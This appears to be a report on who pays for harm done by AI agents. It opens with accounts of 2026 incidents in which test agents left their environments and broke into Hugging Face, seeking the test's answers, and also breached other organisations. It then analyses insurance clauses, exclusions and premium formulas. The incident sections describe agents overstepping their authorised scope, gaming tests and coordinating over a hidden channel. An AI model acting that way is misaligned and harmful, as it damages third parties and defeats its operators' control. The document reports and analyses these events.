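The best-documented intrusion began as a test of how well two OpenAI models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and said it had run the test without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI meant the models to attack only the test's own targets, but they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that its servers might hold the test's answers.

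Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, made over four and a half days from July 9 to 13. Most of the attempts failed, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. But OpenAI's technical report describes agents running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copying four private code repositories and gaining administrator-level control of a group of servers. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and software it offers the public. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to the tests.

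The agents also used login details already exposed on the internet to access one account at each of four other online services. They passed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services, and nobody has publicly reported a loss from this part of the incident.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself through a combination of signals in its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said the company had rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agents had carried out the attack.

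OpenAI had missed several chances to find out first. Around May 26, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents probing the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after agents had crashed an internal service, investigators found that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

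On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 set off the investigation that identified the culprit. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own inquiry.

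The agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, triggered the alert on July 19. The alert on July 5 likewise followed an outage at OpenAI. This fits the prediction that companies monitor agents more closely inside their own systems. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which a plaintiff could quote to argue that the company was careless.

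### What the investigation cost

OpenAI's clearest expense has been finding out what its agents did. By early August it had searched more than 7 billion logs, using 3 million hours of processor time. Three infrastructure experts valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million, and probably about $7 million (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). Some of that may have come out of the existing research budget, in which case it delayed research instead of adding to OpenAI's spending.

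The search then grew, and by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes of data, including records of its agents' intrusions in Australia (Kitson, 2026, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*). At that rate, a month would cost more than $15 million.

OpenAI also added new controls to its model training, including more use of AI models to monitor other models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had made the controls more urgent but that they were not a direct reaction to it, so their whole cost should not be attributed to the intrusion.

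No court ordered any of this spending. Forlini points to OpenAI's uncertain legal position and its plan to sell shares to the public as likely motives. A company can therefore spend heavily in response to an unauthorized action without owing anyone damages. But this spending depends on the company's records and reputation. A small deployer that kept few logs would have little to search and no investors watching how thoroughly it searched.

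Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the company's loss. It mentions staff working around the clock, outside specialists and rebuilt machines, and Hugging Face bore those costs, at least at first.

### Why the victim did not sue

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the agents' full traces for researchers to study, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defenses. He made these requests instead of filing a claim, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July. TechSpot observed that agreeing could reveal how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened and could set expectations for later incidents.

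Delangue asked for the $100 million in computing power and for the benefit of a whole community, not as an estimate of damage. A court awarding compensation would have started from Hugging Face's actual losses, which may have been modest by comparison. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* that Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for $13 billion. The intrusion plainly did not ruin the business, though nobody can know what Nvidia would have paid without it.

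Delangue also did little to prepare for a lawsuit. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue's belief that "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, which would be awkward for anyone who had to prove an intentional break-in. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an August interview, Delangue compared the agents to a dishwasher that leaks because someone set it up badly. Delangue still wanted the companies that create such agents to be accountable, and called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by agents. In Delangue's view, traces would let outsiders tell a human mistake from a fault in the AI.

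State attorneys general have pressed OpenAI harder than its victim, Hugging Face, has. On August 4, State attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, and asked it to preserve all relevant documents. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group of 15 states, the group also asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and to stop the tests until it could show they were under control. Alabama went further and subpoenaed OpenAI on August 24, with the Alabama Attorney General (2026) citing the company's "lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Any penalty would normally go to the state, not to Hugging Face.

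The first lawsuit over the incident came from a group that was not involved in it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorization. LASST argues that it can sue because it diverted staff time and money to deal with the hack. It alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also lists other incidents, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

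LASST is not asking for damages, and Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, is not a party, so it will receive nothing even if LASST wins everything it wants. The order could still be costly for OpenAI, which could face penalties for contempt if it broke it.

### The Australian government's statistics portal

OpenAI's wider search found intrusions that nobody had connected to the company. The most serious began on June 18, when an agent was looking for figures on Australia's spending on medicines. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) describes how the agent broke into a statistics service belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and gained the ability to write files to the server. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

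This case may be more worrying for ordinary deployers than the one at Hugging Face, because the agent's assignment had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI had already seen something similar inside its own network in May, when an agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to break through the network controls.

OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion on August 11, 54 days after it happened. Australian officials heard of the breaches almost three months after they happened, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI therefore knew about the intrusion for roughly a month before the Australian government did. The Australian public found out in late September.

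OpenAI apologized for the access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It promised money to improve Australia's cyber defenses and to set up a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Among the victims of the 2026 intrusions, only the Australian government is known to have been promised money by the company responsible. It is also the victim with the most power to cause OpenAI trouble. Stone argues that governments should not have to bear the burden of cleanup, and in this case Australian officials had to investigate a break-in that a private company had caused by accident.

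### Victims who had not noticed

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model had entered a real organization's systems, and three organizations were affected in total. The earliest incidents dated from April.

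Anthropic had told the models to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text, a common exercise in computer security. It had also told them that everything was a simulation without internet access. In fact, they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

In the most serious of the three incidents, a model took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. It continued after recognizing that the system was real. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose stolen credentials the model used to go further. Anthropic does not identify the owners of the other 14. In the third, a model scanned about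 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic sent notices to the three organizations on July 27. By July 30 it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. The Hugging Face incident is public because the company's monitoring worked, so it is weak evidence of how often victims notice. Anthropic found these victims by reading its own transcripts, so finding them did not depend on their monitoring. Two organizations are far too few for an estimate, but both would probably have remained unaware if Anthropic had not looked.

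SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider review found a January 2026 intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in a batch of transcripts that Anthropic's first review had missed.

Meta's case became public through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites people familiar with the matter who said that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another organization's service, and blamed a setup error by Irregular. Irregular said it was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Neither Meta nor Irregular has named the victim, and the victim's losses are not public.

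If the victim of such an intrusion sued, the AI company and its contractor might each blame the other. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but it was describing how it reviews its own mistakes, not admitting legal liability.

### Which incidents become public

Google's models made three similar intrusions. According to Willison (2026), Google knew about them in July and disclosed them in September, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google's explanation was that its models had done no harm and had stopped as soon as they determined that they were inside a real company.

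An incident usually becomes public because a victim notices and speaks up, the company behind the agent searches its records and publishes what it finds, or someone tells a reporter. Large AI companies keep detailed logs and attract reporters. Lemkin and Crane had audiences who would read about a deleted database. A small firm whose agent quietly overspends each week has no such logs or audience, and often no reason to tell anyone. The known cases therefore lean toward dramatic failures at companies that were able and willing to talk about them, or that a newspaper was about to expose.

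For the same reason, nobody can turn these cases into a rate. Five public intrusions would mean ten in total if half of all intrusions become public, but 100 if only one in 20 does. A rate also requires the number of agents at work, which is unknown.

Anthropic's review comes closest to giving a rate, with six intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But that figure describes models told to attack something, without the safeguards that customers get, and it excludes any intrusions the review missed. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test by a factor of more than 100. An insurer that used the summer's intrusions to price coverage for a hotel's purchasing agent could be wrong by a factor of hundreds. It would also learn nothing about unwanted orders, which are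 probably a likelier source of loss for a hotel.

The table traces each case from the harm to any payment for it. In the two deletions, the owners quickly knew what had happened and whose product was involved, but nobody is known to have pursued a claim to judgment. In most of the intrusions, the victims depended on the AI company to tell them they had something to claim for.

| Case | Who detected the harm | How the agent was traced | Liability | Who bore the cost | Effect on premiums |
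|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The user | Known from the start | No known ruling | The user, with the offer of a refund | Unknown |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The company | Known from the start, with blame split among four companies | No known ruling | PocketOS and its customers | Unknown |
| OpenAI at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, within days | The two companies compared evidence | No claim by the victim; LASST's suit seeks no damages | Each company paid for its own response | Unknown |
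| OpenAI in Australia, June 2026 | OpenAI, after 54 days | OpenAI's own review | No known ruling | The government, with a promise of funding from OpenAI | Unknown |
| Anthropic, three organizations, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in July; two victims had not noticed | Anthropic's own transcripts | No known claim | Not public | Unknown |
| Meta, disclosed August 2026 | Not public | Meta confirmed it after a press report | No known claim | Not public | Unknown |
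| Google, disclosed September 2026 | Google knew by July | Google confirmed it after a reporter asked | No known claim | Not public; Google says there was no harm | Unknown |

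## What insurance policies say about losses caused by agents

The text of insurance policies is better evidence of what insurers would pay than the known incidents, which reveal little about it. Every policy begins with a promise to pay for certain events. Definitions and exclusions narrow that promise, and endorsements, which are pages added to the standard text, can change any part of the policy. Many losses from unauthorized actions fall outside the opening promise, so the insurer can refuse the claim without relying on an exclusion.

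### What each policy requires before it pays

General liability insurance covers a business's liability to others for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. In the standard American form, property damage means harm to tangible property or the loss of its use, and electronic data doesn't count as tangible. The policy would cover a business whose warehouse robot damages a visitor's car, but not one whose office agent deletes the visitor's files. In *America Online v. St. Paul* (2003), customers alleged that AOL's new software had damaged data and programs on their computers. A federal appeals court held that the insurer did not have to defend AOL, largely because data and programs are not tangible property.

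Cyber insurance covers first-party losses, such as the cost of restoring data, and liability to others. Payment usually depends on a security failure. Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), a policy posted on the British Kendo Association's website, covers the cost of recovering data only when it is "a direct result of a Security Breach". Chubb's sample policy for small businesses starts its definition of a cyber incident with a network security failure. CFC's *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025) pays costs that result directly from a "cyber event".

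The kendo association must also first discover the breach during the policy period. A deployer that never checks what its agent did won't discover a breach and so can't claim for its own losses, which gives it a small reason to check. Liability cover can instead make late disclosure slightly cheaper for the policyholder, as the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's 2026 cyber endorsement does by covering liability for failing to disclose a breach in time.

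Technology errors-and-omissions insurance, or tech E&O, covers companies that sell technology. An older policy form from Beazley (2016) pays damages when a customer claims that a product failed to do its job because of a negligent act, error or omission, or an unintentional breach of contract. This coverage suits a company that sells agents, but it doesn't cover the loss of the company's own files if an agent deletes them, and a business that doesn't sell technology, such as a hotel, would rarely buy it.

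Crime insurance covers losses such as theft by employees, forgery and fraudulent transfers. The standard American form defines an employee as a natural person, which excludes AI agents. An agent's mistake, such as ordering too many chairs, is not fraud either. Even when there is fraud, cover may depend on whether the person who committed it was authorized to use the computer system. In *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), a health insurer had paid more than $18 million on fake claims that medical providers entered into its computers. New York's highest court held that the health insurer's policy covered computer fraud by hackers who gained unauthorized access, but not false information entered by authorized users.

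Directors' and officers' insurance, or D&O, covers claims against a company's leaders over how they managed it. It might pay for the directors' defense if shareholders accuse them of ignoring warnings about the company's AI agents, but it would not pay for the damage the agents did.

### Losses without a security breach

The deletion at PocketOS is hard to fit into any of these policies. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that the agent used valid credentials, so there was no attacker and possibly nothing to trigger coverage. It adds that a policy becomes less likely to pay as agents gain autonomy, because an agent that makes changes itself can cause a loss without a break-in.

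A deployer could compare its agent to a dishonest employee, whose data theft many cyber insurers cover as unauthorized access. The insurer would answer that the deployer gave the agent the login and the task, and that the agent merely did the task badly. The outcome would probably depend on how the policy defines unauthorized use. Chubb advises insurance brokers to ask whether an exclusion for an "authorised instruction" could prevent payment in cases of deepfake fraud. The same exclusion could be a problem for a company whose agent sent the instruction.

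Clauses on system failure may help the deployer more. A form from Beazley (2021) pays for lost business after either a security breach or a system failure, and its data recovery clause isn't limited to breaches either. Tokio Marine HCC (2026) sets separate limits for "malicious" and "operational" system failures. If an agent deletes a database and the business can't operate, the insurer may still argue that the system didn't fail because it correctly carried out a bad command.

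When an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the victim's own cyber policy fits the event well, because an outsider got past the victim's security. The deployer's policy fits badly, because nobody has breached the deployer's own systems. A Beazley liability wording, for example, covers the deletion of stored data, or a failure to stop malicious code from spreading to other people's systems, only when this results directly from a failure of security to prevent a breach.

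The victim's insurer would therefore pay first. It could then sue the deployer in the victim's place, but it would face the same difficulties of tracing and proof as the victim. If it doesn't sue, the cost of agents' intrusions goes into the premiums of companies that may not use agents.

A loss caused by a hijacked agent is closer to what cyber insurers meant to cover, because a criminal was behind it. The insurer might still argue that nobody breached the deployer's security, since the attacker only sent an email that the agent read. Coalition (2024) addressed part of this problem by adding an "AI security event" to its cyber coverage. The term applies when AI causes a failure of computer systems' security, so it still doesn't help a company whose agent misused a valid login.

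### What cyber insurers were saying in August 2026

*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language. Most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI instead of adding exclusions. The article, by Reuters, is based on eight executives and a number of analysts. Eight executives are too few to represent a market worth nearly $15 billion a year, and they had an interest in reassuring customers.

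QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, said that AI amplifies existing risks, and that QBE's policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That commitment does not include damage an agent causes without such an incident. Reuters describes a case in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla, which sells AI insurance, called cases with no conventional attacker "the harder cases".

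Some insurers were discussing exclusions. Jenny Soubra of Verisk, an insurance data company, said these talks included losses that a single model or platform causes at many organizations at once. They also included losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. Much unauthorized spending by agents would fall into this second group.

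### The exclusions of January 2026

Exclusions have gone further outside cyber insurance. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms that underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to an estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurers. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies on products and completed work.

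PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces all three forms. The forms define generative AI as a learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. An agent built on a language model meets this definition because it produces text and code to act. Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion but object that it treats a program that answers a question the same as one that carries out long plans. An insurer that wants to charge for covering agents would need to distinguish the two.

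These exclusions remove less coverage for companies that deploy office agents than the publicity suggests, because general liability insurance didn't cover deleted data, excess purchases or most intrusions even without them. They matter much more for agents that control machinery and for chatbots whose users are physically harmed.

The exclusions may also affect disputes over older policies. PropertyCasualty360 writes that ISO never contemplated AI exposures in its general liability forms and that the exclusions clarify this. It also says that adding an exclusion will generally reduce coverage. A company whose policy has no exclusion could quote that last statement as evidence that its policy covers AI.

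The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for D&O and E&O policies and for fiduciary policies, which protect people who manage employee benefits. It excludes claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to Policyholder Pulse, it also excludes claims over a company's statements about AI, alleged violations of AI laws, and demands to investigate or monitor AI risks. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes wording that extends it to AI use "by any person or entity". A consultant could therefore lose cover because a supplier, or even a thief, had used AI.

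Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate output. Reuters (2025) observed that a statistical model might qualify. Haynes Boone, a law firm that represents policyholders, found that another insurer excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. The firm stresses that customers can negotiate such terms. A large company with a good broker probably can, but a small one may not discover the exclusion until it makes a claim.

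Berkley's exclusion could reduce coverage for unauthorized actions more than all three ISO forms. If an agent ruins a customer's data, the claim most likely to succeed is for professional negligence. E&O insurance covers such claims, but Berkley's exclusion removes that coverage.

Insurers can also reduce cover without adding an explicit AI exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that they may narrow a definition or revise a standard form instead. It also notes that a claim's legal classification often determines which policy applies. If several insurers each stop covering a different part of the risk, a company with five policies can still have no cover for a particular event.

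### How many policies contain an exclusion

American insurers usually need a state regulator's approval before they use a new policy form. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests for AI exclusions. Trout and colleagues and PYMNTS both take this figure from an April 2026 article in the technology publication The Information. PYMNTS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants, and reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

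The figure describes requests, so it doesn't mean that 80% of policies exclude AI. An insurer can get approval for a form and never use it, or use it only for certain customers. The count probably also misses much of the surplus lines market, where insurers take on unusual risks and generally don't need approval for their forms. Some of these insurers had already excluded AI, according to Independent Agent.

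There is little evidence on how many insurers use the ISO exclusion forms. Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. Testudo sells cover to companies that lose it elsewhere, so it had a reason to expect wide adoption. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, still didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* says that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. Most business policies run for a year, so an exclusion reaches each customer only at renewal.

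Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who can't exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler also interviewed, expects insurers to adopt exclusions quickly but sees competition as a limit. Nearly every business now uses AI, so excluding it makes a policy less attractive, and a rival insurer may cover the risk and charge for it.

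### The estimate that 90% of exposure is silent

The estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026 has a less certain origin. Trout and colleagues attribute it to a fact sheet by Aon, a large insurance broker that employs three contributors to their report. According to their bibliography, they consulted the sheet on December 31, 2025, so the estimate seems to be older than the date they give it. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, repeated it in July as a finding of Trout and colleagues' report.

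A precise measurement would require insurers to know how much agent risk they hold, but Trout and colleagues quote an observation that many insurance managers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks". The figure is best read as a broker's judgment that very few policies mention agents, which is plausible. The figure may also be out of date, because Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis that professional liability insurers moved from silence to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026.

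Silent exposure also doesn't guarantee cover. If a cyber policy doesn't mention AI, its insurer may still owe nothing for the deletion at PocketOS, because no breach occurred. The 90% therefore includes losses that insurers would pay, losses they would refuse and losses that would end in a dispute. Coalition, which sells explicit cover, accuses other insurers of "strategic silence" that leaves customers to find out in court whether they are covered.

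It is also unclear how well underwriters know their customers' precautions. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered their policyholders' AI risk management adequate. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people about different things, so the gap between their results is weak evidence that underwriters misjudge their customers. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews quotes the insurance executive Panos Leledakis, who could not confirm that insurers yet treated AI governance as a standard or decisive criterion.

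### Policies that cover AI by name

Insurers that cover AI by name either add an endorsement to an ordinary policy or sell a separate policy. CFC has added AI wording to its technology errors and omissions, professional liability and cyber policies, according to Rosanes. Such endorsements often have a sublimit, a lower cap for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover that could collect only $500,000 on an AI claim.

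PYMNTS reports that separate policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will need limits ten to a hundred times higher. For the hotel or the wholesaler, $2 million would be plenty, so what the policy covers matters more than its limit.

Testudo's policy, as Independent Agent describes it, covers liability for five kinds of harm caused by AI outputs: negligent errors that cost someone else money, defamation and infringement of intellectual property, bodily injury, property damage, and unintended disclosure of protected information. A customer whose records an agent destroyed could claim for a negligent error if the insurer accepts that a deletion command is an "output". The policy does not cover the deployer's own records, because all five are liabilities to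 third parties.

Testudo targets companies that use other firms' AI. It does not yet insure developers, companies that sell AI as a service, or those that customize a foundation model into a product. It promises to avoid invasive, time-consuming audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but leaves Testudo with less information to distinguish careful deployers from careless ones.

Armilla and the German reinsurer Munich Re sell cover for models that underperform or produce false output. When Armilla launched a policy at Lloyd's in 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that it would pay if an AI tool performed worse than in Armilla's initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This trigger suits deteriorating performance better than unauthorized actions, because an agent that exceeds its authority in 2% of its tasks on the first day and still does so a year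 later has not become worse.

Other companies combine insurance with control of the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certifies agents as well as insuring them. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million in October. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions in advance and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If Harbor can do this, it will be able to observe directly what agents do, which most insurers can't. But a deployer that fears lawsuits may be reluctant to let another company collect records of its agents' actions.

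Even a policy that explicitly covers agents can exclude the largest losses. Aon told the *Financial Times*, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend excluding, for now, losses caused by failures of the underlying model.

To apply such an exclusion, someone has to show whether the model or the deployer's own setup caused the loss. American courts generally require the policyholder to prove that a loss falls within the policy's coverage and the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. A deployer with no record of what the agent did may be unable to prove that the loss falls within the coverage. Once that is clear, though, a sparse record can help the deployer, because the insurer will struggle to prove that the model caused the loss.

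### A deleted database, clause by clause

The wholesaler spent $500,000 rebuilding its deleted order database and lost $1.5 million in profit, and its supplier owes it at most $60,000. Suppose the wholesaler has general liability, crime and D&O policies, and a cyber policy with a $5 million limit and a $25,000 deductible. The cyber policy covers data recovery after a security breach, and lost business after a breach or a system failure.

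| Clause | What it requires | How it applies | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability, property damage | Liability to someone else for harm to tangible property | The wholesaler lost its own data, which isn't tangible | $0 |
| General liability, CG 40 47 | Harm that arises out of generative AI | The policy would not have paid anyway | No effect |
| Crime, employee theft | Theft by a person on the staff | The agent is software and took nothing | $0 |
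| Crime, computer fraud | Someone's fraudulent use of a computer | Nobody committed fraud | $0 |
| D&O | A claim against a director or officer | Nobody has made one | $0 |
| Cyber, data recovery | A security breach | The agent used its own login | Probably $0 |
| Cyber, lost business | A breach or a system failure | The insurer and the wholesaler may disagree about "system failure" | $0 to $1,475,000 |
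| Supplier's tech E&O | The supplier's legal liability to the wholesaler | The contract caps that liability | At most $60,000 |

If the insurer rejects the argument about system failure, the wholesaler bears at least $1,940,000 of its loss. If the insurer accepts it, the cyber policy pays the $1.5 million in lost profit less the deductible, and the wholesaler bears at least $465,000. An endorsement that caps coverage for AI losses at $500,000 would raise that minimum to $1,440,000. If the data recovery clause also covered system failures, and the policy had no such cap, the wholesaler would pay only its $25,000 deductible. Two companies could buy cyber insurance with the same headline limit and bear very different shares of the same loss.

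The supplier's E&O insurer may pay nothing even if the supplier is at fault; for example, a supplier with a $100,000 deductible would pay the whole $60,000 itself. The cap in the contract protects the insurer as well as the supplier, so the insurer has little reason to charge more for an agent that deletes databases.

Suppose the database also held records that 30 shops kept on the wholesaler's ordering website, and each shop sues for $20,000. General liability insurance still doesn't cover data. Beazley's cyber liability wording requires a security failure for coverage. If the wholesaler has E&O insurance because it sells this service to the shops, that policy is the most likely to cover the claims, unless it has an exclusion like Berkley's.

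The wholesaler may still collect nothing, depending on how the policy counts claims. If the 30 suits count as one event, the insurer pays $575,000 after a $25,000 deductible. If they count as 30 separate claims, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Trout and colleagues note that courts have long struggled with this question, and that the usual tests of whether events happened close together in time and place work poorly for software. They suggest that policies state when several AI losses count as one.

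The case of the hotel's chairs is simpler because the agent damaged no property, breached no system and deceived nobody, so none of the ordinary policies is likely to pay the $40,000. Testudo's cover for negligent errors might pay if the workshop sued for its financial loss, but a demand for the price of chairs the hotel ordered is a contract claim, which liability insurers usually exclude.

### Claims and court cases

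These readings remain largely untested in court. Dru Corfield, a lawyer at SDV Fenchurch, said the firm had not yet seen a coverage dispute over an agent that exceeded its instructions (Hughes, *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers*, December 2, 2026). Such disputes may still exist, since this is only one firm's experience. Insurers also settle many claims privately, and they may record a claim over an agent as an ordinary system failure.

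Rosanes cites a 2026 Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals reported that clients had suffered AI-related losses. The survey covers AI in general and counts professionals rather than losses, so it can't show how often agents were responsible or whether anyone paid for the losses.

Courts have not yet ruled on agents, and the older cases favor insurers. AOL's case makes it hard to treat lost data as property damage, and Universal American's makes it hard to treat an authorized user as an intruder. But American courts usually interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, and "system failure" and "unauthorized use" are unclear enough when applied to an agent to give a deployer a reasonable chance of winning coverage.

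### Who bears the cost under today's wordings

When an agent misuses its own access and damages the deployer's business, most of the policies leave the loss with the deployer. If the wholesaler's loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, its expected loss without cover is $19,400 a year after the supplier's contribution. With the broadest cyber policy, the expected loss is $250 a year, and if the insurer never asks about the agent, the premium doesn't rise with the agent's risk to make up the difference. An insurer's refusal to pay can therefore encourage more care than silent cover does.

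Some errors and omissions (E&O) policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude losses caused by AI. When such a policy covers a customer's claim against the company that deployed an agent, the insurer currently pays for a risk it didn't charge for. As AI exclusions spread, the deployer will have to pay such claims itself, and the customer will bear any losses the deployer can't afford to pay.

Only insurance that explicitly covers AI prices unauthorized actions in advance, and it is still a small part of the market. Much of it pays only for third-party claims or for a decline in a model's performance. Insurers will price these actions directly only when they make an agent exceeding its permissions a separate trigger for coverage and charge according to how well the deployer limits those permissions.

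## Attempts to calculate a premium for an agent

To set a premium for unauthorized actions by an AI agent, an insurer must estimate how often it will pay claims and how large they will be. Car insurers can start from records of millions of crashes, but no comparable records exist for agents, so researchers and insurers are trying to calculate premiums from tests, activity logs and assumptions.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

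Zhu (2026) writes in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that insurers can't yet base a price on past claims because few exist, the technology keeps changing, and many customers depend on the same suppliers, so their losses may arrive together. Even the early claims may be hard to find, because an insurer that records an agent's deletion of a database as an ordinary cyber loss can't later count it as an agent's mistake. Zhu therefore wants insurers to record AI causes from the first claim. Public incident databases are of little help in setting prices because, as Trout and colleagues note, they rarely if ever give the exact cost of an incident.

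Waiting for more claims would not solve the problem. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, or about eightfold a year. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then many customers have replaced the agents it describes. Customers also change their setups mid-policy, for example by letting an agent place orders when it previously only drafted them.

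Li says pricing is also difficult because agents leave sparse records and can respond differently to the same instruction each time. When an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI lab, it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. If an insurer can't tell whether a loss came from the model, a careless setup or bad luck, it doesn't know which other customers to charge more.

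### A premium formula, with numbers

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that doesn't depend on a long claims history. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells this kind of insurance and would benefit if other insurers considered agents insurable. The formula is:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

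Severity is the average cost of a loss, probability is the chance of a loss per action, and exposure is the number of actions. The other three factors adjust the result for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once.

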